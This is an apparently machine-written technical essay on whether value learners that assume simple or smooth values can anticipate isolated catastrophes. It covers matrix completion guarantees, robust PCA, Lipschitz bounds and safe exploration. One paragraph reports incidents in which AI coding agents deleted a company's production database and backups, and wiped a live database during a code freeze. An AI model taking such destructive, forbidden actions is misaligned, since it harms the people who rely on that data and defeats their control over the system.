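# Can a learner that assumes values are simple or smooth anticipate isolated catastrophic actions?

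## The question, and the argument that catastrophes must be missed

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to get systems to work out what people want from evidence such as their ratings, choices and everyday behaviour. People can judge only a small part of what a capable system might do, so the system has to guess the rest, usually by assuming that values are simple, or that they are smooth, meaning that similar actions have similar value. This works for most actions, but it may fail for rare actions that are disastrous even though everything resembling them is harmless. There is a fairly short argument that a learner of this kind must miss them.

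### Learning values from a few judgments

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat meant to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the system's current situation, here the temperature. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, here switching the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "heater on below 70°F".

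A *value matrix* has a row for every state and a column for every action, and each cell shows how good that action is in that state. A person could fill in the thermostat's matrix by hand, but most problems are far too big for that.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried computing only some of the cells. Their cells held Q-values: the expected total future reward of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. One of their tasks was to keep a pendulum balanced upright, which they cut into 2,500 states and 1,000 actions, or 2.5 million cells. The finished matrix had an approximate rank of 7. In other words, each row was very nearly a weighted sum of the same seven patterns. A matrix with few such patterns has *low rank*, and low rank is what makes guessing possible. In each round of planning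 they computed a random sample of cells, then filled in the others by looking for a low-rank matrix that roughly agreed with the sample. Mathematicians call this *matrix completion*. On planning tasks like this one, about a fifth of the cells per round gave a policy almost as good as the best one. (They scored the pendulum policy by how far it leaned on average, which is a fair test of balancing but tells us nothing about rare disasters.)

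A computer can calculate Q-values for a pendulum. It cannot calculate what people care about, so developers of chatbots use a *reward model*, a network that they train on human judgments to score outputs or actions and then use to train or select behaviour. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network gives each reply a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible:

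P(reply *i* beats reply *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. The probability also levels off quickly as the difference grows. A reply that scores 1 beats a reply that scores −9 with probability 0.99995, and it beats one that scores −100 with a probability only slightly closer to 1. A rater's pick therefore carries almost no information about whether the losing reply was bad or appalling.

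The network serves as a table that nobody could write out, because there are too many possible replies to list. It returns a number for any prompt and any reply, including the vast majority that no rater saw. Lambert remarks that the preference data are sparse compared with the complexity of what they represent.

### Why the gaps need an assumption

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it, and a system that learns from his behaviour would have to predict it. The system would also have to predict how he would value new technologies and catastrophes that have never happened. He expects statistical methods to be especially unreliable for those catastrophes, because there is no precedent to generalize from.

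Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that any number of models can fit the same data perfectly and still disagree about new cases. Since data alone cannot settle those cases, a learner needs some way of ruling models out or ranking them, which researchers call an inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorems show that if all possible ways of labelling the unseen cases yes or no count equally, every learner averages 50% accuracy on them.

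The usual reply is that possible labellings do not all occur equally often in the world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets are highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks also favour compressible answers. The language model GPT-3 was exponentially more likely to produce simple number sequences than complicated ones, and even language models with random, untrained weights had the same preference. Neural networks therefore share the preference for simplicity found in matrix methods, and it seems to be a large part of why they generalize at all.

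Trial and error can replace assumptions only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell beforehand which is which. Without some further assumption or outside help, no learner can guarantee a good result.

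### What makes a catastrophe isolated

A *catastrophe* here is a harm that must not happen even once, though it need not be enormous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use the word for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, the crash of a robotic vehicle and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Good conduct afterwards does not make up for any of these harms.

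Nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm, so it fits this problem poorly. The standard goal is for the average shortfall per step to shrink towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A system that is 99.99% safe at every step looks excellent on average, but has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe.

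According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of the software company PocketOS said that on April 24, 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's entire production database, and the backups, with a single call to its cloud provider. Deleting things is a routine part of such work and usually harmless, but deleting that database in that state caused the damage. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reported an earlier incident in which an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The catastrophe depends on the combination of a state and an action, so it belongs to a single cell of the value matrix.

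An *isolated catastrophe* is a state-action pair with an extremely bad value whose neighbours look ordinary. Whether a catastrophe is isolated depends on the learner's *representation*, the features it uses to describe situations and actions, because those features determine which pairs count as neighbours. Suppose a learner describes commands by their spelling. The command that deletes the live database may differ by a few characters from one that deletes a scratch copy, so the catastrophe is surrounded by harmless commands. If the learner instead describes commands by how much data they would permanently destroy, the same command is close to other destructive ones and is not isolated.

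### A table with one bad cell

It helps to have an example simple enough to calculate with. Take a value matrix with 1,000 situations and 1,000 actions. Every cell is worth 1 except one, which is worth −100. People judge 50,000 cells picked at random, or 5% of the million, and the learner knows nothing about a situation or an action except its number. Here is a small piece of the table, with brackets around the cells that nobody judged:

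| | Action 87 | Action 88 | Action 89 | Action 90 | Action 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 411 | (1) | (1) | (1) | (1) | (1) |
| Situation 412 | (1) | (1) | (1) | (−100) | (1) |
| Situation 413 | (1) | 1 | (1) | (1) | (1) |
| Situation 414 | (1) | (1) | (1) | (1) | (1) |

With probability 0.95 the bad cell is not among those judged, and the learner sees fifty thousand 1s and nothing else. The natural guess is then 1 everywhere. That guess is off by 101 in the only cell that matters, but because this is one cell in a million, the average absolute error is about 0.0001, which is excellent by almost any ordinary standard.

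The learner could not have identified a catastrophic cell from the data alone, because a table with a single −100 in any one of the 950,000 unjudged cells fits the data just as well as a table of 1s. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a learner would prefer the table of 1s. It treats learning as compression, in which the learner picks the rule that minimizes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given the rule. The learner therefore picks a more complicated rule only when it shortens the description of the data by more than the length it adds. In tests on images of handwritten digits, where colour offered a crude shortcut to the answer, neural networks moved from one kind of feature to another as the data grew, following the same course as an ideal compressor. In the example, specifying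 one cell in a million takes about 20 bits, and if the bad cell is not in the data, adding those bits to the rule does not shorten the description of the data.

In situation 412 all thousand actions look equally good to the learner, so an agent that acts on its estimates and breaks ties at random picks action 90 one time in a thousand. If all situations are equally common, that makes one catastrophe per million decisions on average, and a 63% chance of at least one in the first million. If action 90 also has a slight visible advantage, such as being a bit quicker, and the learner estimates its value at 1.01, the agent takes it every time situation 412 comes up. That makes one catastrophe per thousand decisions on average.

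### The argument

Stated generally, the argument runs like this:

1. The learner fills the gaps in its data by assuming that values have low complexity, whether that means low rank, smoothness or some other kind of simplicity.
2. The mathematical guarantees for filling gaps this way exclude isolated extremes.
3. Some real catastrophes are isolated in the learner's representation.
4. The training data hold no trace of them.
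5. So the learner gives them an ordinary value.
6. So an agent that acts on the learner's estimates will sometimes take them.

The example is constructed so that all four premises hold, given that the sample missed the bad cell, which is why the conclusion looks inescapable there. With real learners and real catastrophes, each premise can fail on its own.

The work on neural networks gives the low-complexity premise decent support, but "low complexity" can mean several things. A rule like "never destroy what nobody can restore" is simple in the sense that it is short, yet it makes value drop sharply between two commands that look almost identical. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the classical theorems connect good generalization to the simplicity of the whole class of models a learner chooses from, but no theorem connects it to the simplicity of the single model that training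 produces. We can't predict what a network will put in a particular empty cell just from knowing that it prefers simple answers.

The premise about guarantees holds for matrix completion. The theorems that began with Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, do not cover tables whose only distinctive content sits in one cell. But a learner without a guarantee can still be right. A guarantee also does not show that a learner will anticipate a catastrophe, because the classical bounds limit only the chance of an error on a case drawn at random. In the example, the learner that predicts 1 everywhere errs on one case in a million, so it could satisfy a very demanding bound of that kind and still miss the catastrophe.

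Whether real catastrophes are isolated depends on how a learner represents actions, so it has to be tested for each learner. If human values vary along only a few dimensions, as some writers hold, a catastrophe may share a dimension with many lesser harms that people have judged.

"No trace" is also a strong condition, because data can bear on an action that nobody has judged. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, about whom he knows nothing, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from things the cousin presumably values, like his health. He thinks values are connected as means and ends, so a system that understood the connections could extend them to catastrophes nobody has ever seen. The learner would have to do much more than fill in a table of numbers, though this may be feasible.

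A learner can also miss a catastrophe that is in its data. In the example, there is a 5% chance that the bad cell is among those judged. A learner that minimizes average error, or allows for occasional rater mistakes, might treat a single −100 among 49,999 ratings of 1 as noise. The conclusion in step 5 would then be true even though the fourth premise was false, and the remedy would be to change the training, since the data already contained the evidence.

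The last step assumes that the agent takes whatever action has the highest estimate, regardless of how much evidence supports that estimate. An agent could instead avoid actions unlike any that people have approved, or consult a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that it can ask what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Such an agent might never take action 90, even with an estimate of 1 for that action.

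## What matrix completion guarantees, and why one extreme cell defeats it

An agent that takes action 90 because its estimate is 1 is relying on a completed table. Mathematicians have proved that, for a large class of tables, a computer can fill in every missing cell without error from a small random sample. But that class excludes the table with one bad cell, and later improvements to the theorems do not cover it either.

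### How a few cells can determine the rest

Two situations and two actions give a table of four cells. For example, the first row might be 2 and 4, and the second row 3 and a blank. If the table has rank 1, its rows are all multiples of the same row, so the second row is 1.5 times the first and the blank must be 6. In any such table, the missing corner is the product of the two corners next to it, divided by the opposite corner. Tables of higher rank need larger blocks, but the arithmetic is similar.

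This rule can predict outcomes worse than anything in the data. Suppose harm is the stakes of a situation multiplied by the destructiveness of the action. People have judged a mildly destructive action at low stakes (−1), the same action at high stakes (−10), and a very destructive action at low stakes (−10). The rule gives −100 for the very destructive action at high stakes, ten times as bad as anything people judged. So low-rank learners can predict some catastrophes. They miss the bad cell in the example because the rest of its row and column holds only 1s, and the rule predicts a 1 from three corners worth 1.

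Completion is possible because a low-rank table contains few free numbers. A table with *n*₁ rows, *n*₂ columns and rank *r* has *r*(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *r*) free numbers, and a learner has to see at least that many cells, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The pendulum table of Yang and colleagues has 2.5 million cells and about 1% as many free numbers (24,451).

The learner usually doesn't know the rank in advance. It could look for the table of lowest rank that agrees with the sample, but Candès and Recht point out that every known exact algorithm for this takes a hopelessly long time on large tables. They replace the rank with a quantity that is easier to minimize. Any table *M* of rank *r* is a sum of *r* layers:

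*M* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + σᵣ*u*ᵣ*v*ᵣᵀ

In each layer, *u* is a pattern over the rows, *v* is a pattern over the columns, and the positive number σ, the *singular value*, is the strength of the layer. The patterns all have length 1, and those over the rows are at right angles to one another, as are those over the columns. The rank is the number of layers. The *nuclear norm*, written ‖*M*‖∗, is the sum of their strengths, σ₁ + … + σᵣ. The method is then:

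minimize ‖*X*‖∗ over all tables *X* that match *M* in every observed cell

Computers can solve this problem efficiently, and the solution tends to have low rank for a geometric reason that Candès and Recht explain in a shorter version of their paper. The tables whose nuclear norm is at most 1 form a solid shape whose extreme points are tables of rank 1. If we expand that shape until it just touches the set of tables that fit the data, the two usually meet at a low-rank table.

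In the running example, the table of 1s has a single layer of strength 1,000, so its nuclear norm is 1,000. The true table, which contains the −100, has two layers of strength 999.9 and 100.9, so its nuclear norm is about 1,101. If the bad cell is not in the sample, both tables fit the data, and the method ranks the table of 1s above the true one because its nuclear norm is smaller.

### A table with a single nonzero cell

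Candès and Recht illustrate this limit before stating any theorem, using a table with a 1 in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. If the learner sees 90% of the cells, picked at random, then 10% of the time it sees only zeros and cannot tell this table from one that is all zeros. To recover the table reliably, it would have to see practically every cell.

This table has rank 1, since every row is a multiple of (0, 0, …, 0, 1). The method measures complexity by rank, and no nonzero table has a lower rank. A learner that assumes low rank can therefore represent the spike.

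Matrix completion can miss the lone 1 because each observation covers only one cell. Candès and Recht compare this with experiments in which each observation was a randomly weighted sum of all the cells. In those experiments, recovery worked over a far larger range of ranks and sample sizes, which they find unsurprising because every observation depends on every cell. The lone 1 would affect all such measurements. But people who rate actions judge one at a time or compare two, and a judgment of one cell gives no information about an unrelated cell.

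### Coherence and the standard theorem

The theorems therefore need a condition that keeps a table's content from sitting in a few places. The usual one limits *coherence*. Each row *i* has a *leverage score*, which measures how much of the table's patterns falls on that row:

leverage of row *i* = (*n*/*r*) × (*u*₁(*i*)² + … + *u*ᵣ(*i*)²)

Here *n* is the number of rows and *u*₁(*i*) is the *i*-th entry of the first pattern. The scores average 1 over all rows, and column scores are defined the same way. The coherence μ₀ is the largest score of any row or column. For a square table, it ranges from 1, when all rows and columns have the same score, to *n*/*r*, when a pattern is confined to a single row or column.

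Chen (2013), in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion*, gives the theorem in a clean form. Suppose that the learner sees each cell of an *n* × *n* table with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then, with high probability, nuclear norm minimization returns the whole table without error, provided that

*p* ≥ *c*₀ μ₀ *r* log²(2*n*) / *n*

where *c*₀ is a fixed constant. If the coherence is small, this comes to a number of cells of order *nr* log² *n*, out of *n*² in total. The factor *nr* reflects the number of free numbers in the table. At least one logarithm is also unavoidable, because random sampling needs some surplus before it has hit every row and column, and nothing can recover a row in which the learner has seen no cell.

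Earlier versions of the theorem had a second condition, on how row patterns line up with column patterns, and Chen proved that nuclear norm minimization works without it. The coherence condition is still necessary. Chen cites Candès and Tao's result that if *p* is below ½ μ₀ *r* log(2*n*) / *n*, there is at least a 25% chance that infinitely many pairs of different tables, all within the allowed rank and coherence, agree on every cell in the sample. No method can tell such tables apart from the sample alone, however much computing power it has.

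In the example, row 412 has a leverage score of 500 and every other row has a score of about 0.5. The coherence is therefore 500, the highest possible for a 1,000 × 1,000 table of rank 2. Putting this into Chen's formula gives *p* ≥ 58*c*₀. Since *p* is a probability and can't exceed 1, even observing every cell would not meet this condition unless the constant *c*₀ were below about 1/58.

### Spikiness, and a cell that is only slightly odd

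Coherence has a drawback as a measure of how extreme a table is, which is that it ignores the strength of the layers. Negahban and Wainwright (2012), in *Restricted Strong Convexity and Weighted Matrix Completion*, proposed a less demanding condition based on *spikiness*. For a table with *n*₁ rows and *n*₂ columns whose cells are all equally likely to enter the sample, it is

α = √(*n*₁*n*₂) × (largest absolute value of any cell) / √(sum of the squares of all cells)

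This is the size of the largest cell divided by the root-mean-square size of the cells. It ranges from 1, when all cells have the same size, to √(*n*₁*n*₂), when only one cell is nonzero. Some tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns show how it differs from coherence:

| Table | Rank | Coherence | Spikiness | Odd cell's share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 1 | 1 | 1 | no odd cell |
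| All 1s except one −1 | 2 | 500 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| All 1s except one −100 (the example) | 2 | 500 | 99.5 | 1% |
| All 0s except one 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

Changing one cell from 1 to −1 raises the coherence from 1 to 500 and leaves the spikiness unchanged. Negahban and Wainwright use a similar case to argue for measuring spikiness. They argue that a small "poisoning" of one cell should hardly affect how well a learner can estimate the table, and under their condition it doesn't. That is sensible if the aim is to get the table roughly right, but their guarantee holds for such a table only because it allows the learner to get the poisoned cell wrong.

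The paper notes that adding the typical size of a cell to a single cell will, with high probability, leave the sample unchanged, even when the observations contain no noise. Its guarantee allows a small leftover error in exchange for the weaker condition.

Low coherence does imply low spikiness. Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere (2024) show in *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* that the spikiness is never more than the coherence times the rank. A table of rank 7 with a coherence of 2 could have a cell up to 14 times the typical size, and Chen's theorem would still cover that cell. So the exact theorems allow some bad cells, as long as the patterns that make them bad also appear in many other cells. The product of stakes and destructiveness can meet this condition.

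### Accurate on average, wrong in one cell

Exact recovery requires data without noise, and human judgments are noisy. Most guarantees for noisy data limit the total squared error over the whole table instead. If we scale the table so that its squares add up to 1, the bound of Negahban and Wainwright for an *n* × *n* table of rank *r* and *N* random observations is, leaving out constants and the noise level, of order

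α² *r* *n* log *n* / *N*

The bound is 0.14 for the table of 1s with 50,000 judgments, and about 2,700 for the example. A learner that put 0 in every cell would have an error of 1, so the bound for the example is useless.

Guessing 1 everywhere gives a squared error of 101² = 10,201, which is about 1% of the table's sum of squares. The bound must fall below that 1% to imply that the learner has detected the bad cell. Ignoring constants, that takes more than 13 billion judgments, whereas checking every cell once takes only a million.

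The table with a −1 shows the opposite problem. Its bound is 0.28 for 50,000 judgments and improves steadily with more. But missing the odd cell contributes only four millionths of the total, so the guarantee can hold, and be fairly tight, even when the learner gets that cell wrong.

An agent needs a stronger guarantee because it chooses the cell with the highest estimate in its row rather than averaging over the table. If every estimate in the row is within ε of the truth, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since at worst the chosen action is overestimated by ε and the best one underestimated by ε. A bound on the total error doesn't ensure this, because all of the error may be in the cell the agent chooses.

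Sam, Chen and Yu (2023) observe in *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that most recovery guarantees concern total squared error, while most analyses in reinforcement learning depend on bounds for each cell. *Near-optimal Rank Adaptive Inference of High Dimensional Matrices* (2025) still lists cell-by-cell versions of its own results as future work, and names reinforcement learning as a field that often requires them.

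*Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2023) proves such a bound for a table of average rewards with *m* rows and *n* columns, from which the learner draws *T* noisy cells at random. If the table's content is well spread out, the largest error in any cell shrinks roughly like √((*m* + *n*)/*T*). But the theorem requires *T* to be at least of the order of the coherence squared, times *r*², times (*m* + *n*), times further factors. In the example, the product of the first three factors is already 2 billion.

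### Choosing which cells to look at

All of these results assume a random sample that ignores the table's content. Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2015), in *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, showed that a learner can do better if it chooses which cells to look at. They argue that the theorems need low coherence only because the sampling is uniform, since a uniform sample misses most of a table's content when that content is in a few cells. They instead sample cell (*i*, *j*) with a probability proportional to the leverage of row *i* plus the leverage of column *j*. Nuclear norm minimization then recovers any table of rank *r* from about *nr* log² *n* cells, whatever its coherence.

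In the example, a learner following this rule would sample nearly all of row 412 and column 90, where the leverage scores are 500, and little of the rest of the table. It would certainly sample the bad cell. But leverage scores depend on the complete table, so a learner that knew them would already know where to look.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried a two-phase procedure. The learner samples some cells uniformly, estimates the leverage scores from them, and uses those estimates to choose the remaining cells. They tested it on 500 × 500 tables of rank 5 whose rows and columns declined in importance at an adjustable rate. At mild to moderate rates, the procedure needed about 31,000 cells, or an eighth of the table, which is about as many as it took with the true scores. Uniform sampling needed many more when the decline was steeper. Using the estimated scores to choose even just the last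 10% of the sampled cells improved recovery markedly.

In those tables, though, the important rows were important in many of their cells, so a first random sample was bound to find signs of them. Chen and colleagues say that when a few elements hold almost all the content, the estimated scores will be poor and the method will perform worse. *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) describes the procedure as identifying the "spiky" parts of a table and concentrating measurements there, but it can only do this for spikes that show up in the first phase.

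In the example, suppose the learner looks at 50,000 cells in the first phase. It has a 95% chance of finding only 1s. The estimated scores then differ from row to row only by chance, so nothing singles out row 412. If the learner looks at another 50,000 cells in the second phase, it has about a 10% chance overall of having seen the bad cell, the same as if it had picked all 100,000 at random.

Krishnamurthy and Singh (2014), in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation*, let the learner decide how much of each column to read. It checks whether a few random cells of the next column fit a combination of the columns it has already read in full. If they do, it fills in the column from that combination. Otherwise it reads the whole column. The method needs no condition on the row space (the patterns over the columns), so a handful of unusual columns do no harm. But the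 column space (the patterns over the rows) must still have low coherence, because otherwise a few cells might not reveal that a column is unusual. Column 90 of the example consists of 999 ones and one −100. If the learner checks 50 of its cells, it has a 5% chance of seeing the −100. Otherwise it fills the column with 1s.

They also note that no strategy, adaptive or not, can recover a table with a single nonzero cell from fewer than on the order of all its cells. This is easy to see. As long as every answer is 0, the learner finds out only that those cells are 0, and it has no reason to prefer any remaining cell for its next question. If the nonzero cell is equally likely to be anywhere in a table of a million, half a million questions give a 50% chance of finding it. (Questions about many cells at once would be another matter, since about 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one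 cell in a million by repeated halving.)

### LoRa-PI: dropping coherence and keeping spikiness

The 2024 paper by Stojanovic and colleagues brings the two lines of work together, with adaptive sampling and a guarantee for every cell. Their algorithm, LoRa-PI (for low-rank policy iteration), starts with some policy, estimates the table of Q-values for that policy, switches to the policy that takes the best-looking action in each state, and repeats. The estimation step goes as follows:

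1. The algorithm spends half of its budget on state-action pairs picked uniformly at random. From each one it follows the policy for a while and adds up the rewards, which gives a noisy value for that cell.
2. It splits the resulting, mostly empty table into layers, throws away the weak ones as noise, and computes leverage scores from those that remain. No row or column gets a score near zero, so each keeps some chance of selection.
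3. It picks a small number of rows and columns at random, favouring those with high scores, and spends the other half of the budget on the cells in them.
4. It fills in each remaining cell from the cells where its row and column cross the selected ones, with a correction for the uneven selection. This is the rectangle rule from earlier, with a block of cells in place of each known corner.

With *S* states and *A* actions, the number of samples needed to get every cell within ε of the truth is of order

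α² (*S* + *A*) / ε²

leaving out several other factors. According to Stojanovic and colleagues, comparable methods that select rows and columns uniformly need a further factor equal to the coherence. In a table with concentrated patterns that factor can be as large as the table is wide, so removing it is a real advance. It means, for instance, that a few states may follow a pattern of their own without ruining the guarantee.

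The bound still depends on the spikiness α. For a table with one nonzero cell, α² equals *SA*, the number of cells, so the bound becomes *SA*(*S* + *A*)/ε², or (*S* + *A*)/ε² times the number of cells. With 1,000 states, 1,000 actions, and ε no larger than the nonzero value of 1, the bound is at least 2 billion samples for a million cells. For the running example, α²(*S* + *A*) is about 20 million, or twenty times the number of cells.

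The table with one −1 has a spikiness of only 1, but that cell is just as hard to find as before. The short form of the bound wrongly implies that LoRa-PI could find it with a few thousand samples, because it leaves out some factors. One is the fourth power of the *condition number*, the strength of the strongest layer divided by that of the weakest. The layers in this table have strengths of about 1,000 and 2, so the condition number is about 500 and its fourth power is about 60 billion. An isolated cell makes the bound enormous through the spikiness if the cell is extreme and through the condition number if it is not.

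### Low rank plus exceptions

Another natural idea is to stop insisting that the whole table be simple. *Robust principal component analysis* treats a table as the sum of a low-rank part *L* and a *sparse* part *S*, one that is zero in most cells. The sparse part can hold exceptions of any size. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, separate the two by solving

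minimize ‖*L*‖∗ + λ × (sum of the absolute values in *S*), subject to *L* + *S* = *M*

with λ = 1/√*n* for an *n* × *n* table. They proved that this recovers both parts exactly if *L* has low coherence and not too high a rank, and if the exceptions are in random places and not too numerous. One of their applications is surveillance video, with each frame as a column: the still background ends up in *L* and the people walking through it in *S*.

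This way of describing a table suits the example well if the learner can see the whole table. Leaving the −100 in the low-rank part gives a total penalty of about 1,101. Moving it to *S* gives about 1,003, which is 1,000 for the table of 1s plus 101/√1,000, or about 3, for the exception. The method will therefore describe the table as "1 everywhere, except in this cell", as a person would.

The method can identify the exception only because the cell is visible. When some cells are missing, *L* + *S* has to match the data only in the observed cells. An exception in an unobserved cell would increase the penalty without improving the fit, so the method never puts one there. Candès and colleagues have a theorem for the case where the learner sees 10% of the table and some of those cells are corrupt, but it guarantees the recovery of *L* alone.

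*Robust Matrix Completion* (Klopp, Lounici and Tsybakov, 2014) extends the approach to noisy data. It says there is "no hope for recovering the unobserved entries" of the sparse part, so it treats all of those entries as zero. *Static and Dynamic Robust PCA and Matrix Completion* (2018), a review, likewise says that if a table is both sparse and of low rank, nobody can interpolate a missing nonzero cell without extra assumptions.

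This is no great loss for the uses these researchers had in mind. Klopp and colleagues give the example of malicious users who enter false ratings into a recommendation system. The false ratings belong in *S*, the operator wants *L*, and a false rating that nobody entered does no damage. With catastrophes, however, the exceptions are what matters, and writing zero for an unseen one amounts to declaring the action safe. A system that kept only *L* as its estimate of value would discard even catastrophes that people had reported.

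### Why a more complex learner would do no better

The learners so far all favour low rank in some form, but a learner without that preference would face the same problem. The data are the same whether an unjudged cell is worth 1 or −100, so any rule for turning data into estimates gives that cell the same estimate *x* in both cases. The error is |*x* − 1| in one case and |*x* + 100| in the other. These add up to at least 101, so the learner is off by at least 50.5 in one of the two cases. If the learner makes random choices, the same bound applies to its average error.

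This argument doesn't depend on rank, smoothness or simplicity. It applies equally to a neural network with a trillion parameters, a lookup table and an ideal statistician. So in the example, the first premise of the argument for missed catastrophes isn't needed to explain the miss. The learner misses the bad cell because the data contain no information about it, and a preference for complicated answers wouldn't add any. A learner that expected a catastrophe somewhere and marked one unjudged cell at random would have a 1 in 950,000 chance of being right. To have a 90% chance of including the bad cell, it would have to mark 855,000 cells as catastrophic, nearly all of them wrongly.

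Knowing more about the table as a whole doesn't help much either. A learner that knew the table has rank 2 could rule out the table of 1s. If it also knew that all the cells but one are worth 1, it could be sure that one cell is different but still not know which action to avoid.

The argument requires the cell to be independent, meaning that neither the judged cells nor anything else the learner knows makes one value for it more likely than another. The example is built to meet this condition, but real actions may not. Their descriptions may resemble those of actions people have condemned, and a cell may be missing from the data because people expected the action to be harmful and avoided it.

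## How smoothness sets the width of a catastrophe, and how planning widens it

In the table with one bad cell, the learner identified situations and actions only by number, so no cell was closer to the bad one than any other. Real actions have descriptions, and some descriptions are more similar than others. If value changes gradually as the description changes, a judgment of one action also limits the possible values of actions with similar descriptions.

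The *Lipschitz constant* L makes "gradually" exact. It is the largest rate at which a function can change per unit of distance between inputs, so for any two inputs *x* and *x*′:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ L × (distance from *x* to *x*′)

### Smooth is not the same as low rank

Shuffling the rows and columns of a table leaves its rank unchanged but destroys its smoothness, because smoothness depends on which cells are close to one another.

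A table can also be smooth without having low rank. Suppose the state is the correct setting of a dial, the action is the setting the agent picks, and the value is minus the distance between them. Value changes slowly everywhere, yet with 1,000 settings the table has rank 1,000, the highest possible. But three rank-1 layers account for 99.5% of its sum of squares, so a table of rank 3 approximates it closely.

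Shah, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, proved that any Lipschitz Q-function is a sum of layers, possibly infinitely many, if states and actions are points in boxes of finite size. A finite number of these layers can approximate the Q-function with as small a mean squared error as we like. Smoothness therefore implies approximately low rank, but only on average over the table.

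### How wide a catastrophe has to be

If value falls from 1 to −100, it falls by 101, and with a Lipschitz constant of L that takes a distance of at least 101/L. Suppose that numbers between 0 and 1 describe each action and that L is 1,010. The fall then takes a distance of at least 0.1. Every action within 0.1 of the catastrophe is worth less than 1, and every action within 0.05 of it is worth −49.5 or less. A bounded slope therefore gives every deep catastrophe a visible surrounding region, and deeper ones have wider regions. (A cell worth −1 among 1s could be as narrow as 2/1,010, or about 0.002.)

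Near misses are therefore evidence of a catastrophe nearby. The narrowest pit that L allows is a cone that rises from −100 at the centre to 1 at the rim. If two numbers describe each action, a random action inside the pit is worth about −33 on average, and a quarter of the actions there are worth less than −50. With ten numbers, nearly all of the pit's volume is close to the rim, so the average is about −8 and only one action in 1,100 is worth less than −50. In high dimensions, then, a learner that tries a random action inside the pit will almost always find a mild failure.

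A value of −8 gives the learner a place to look, though a shallow dip could produce the same value, so the learner can't yet tell what lies at the centre. With ten more judgments, each a small step along a different dimension, it can find the direction in which value is falling.

The bound does not help if value jumps discontinuously, because then no finite L exists. Such jumps can occur when commands are compared by their spelling, as with the command that deletes the live database.

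### How many judgments it takes to find one

To be sure of landing in a pit of radius 0.1, a learner needs about ten probes along every dimension. The total is on the order of 10² probes if two numbers describe a situation and action together, and 10¹⁰ if ten numbers do. Random probing is no better, since a random probe hits the pit about 3% of the time in two dimensions and about once in 4 billion tries in ten.

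Shah and colleagues give the corresponding limit for learning a whole Q-function. If *d*₁ numbers describe the state and *d*₂ describe the action, learning a Lipschitz Q-function to within ε takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + 2) samples. With five numbers for each and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹² samples, ignoring constants.

If the Q-function also has low rank, their algorithm replaces *d*₁ + *d*₂ with the larger of the two, reducing the figure to 10⁷. They proved this only for agents that discount the future fairly steeply. The reduction also depends on the rank staying low, and a narrow pit raises the rank. Smoothness can therefore make an isolated catastrophe findable in principle but still far too difficult to find in practice.

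### Certifying untried actions

A learner may not need to find the catastrophe if it can establish that particular actions are safe. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) used this idea to build SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best action while trying only actions worth at least some threshold *h*. They applied it to several problems, including electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in patients recovering from injuries, where the wrong pattern could cause pain. The researchers call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about the function that gives each action's value, so they assume a known Lipschitz constant and at least one action known to be safe.

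The algorithm models value with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. After some observations, the model gives every action an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and large far from it. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

1. It computes a lower bound ℓ on the value of each action by subtracting a multiple β of σ from μ. (Sui and colleagues write the multiplier as a square root, but later papers call it β.)
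2. It certifies an untried action *x*′ if some action *x* that it has already certified satisfies ℓ(*x*) − L × (distance from *x* to *x*′) ≥ *h*.
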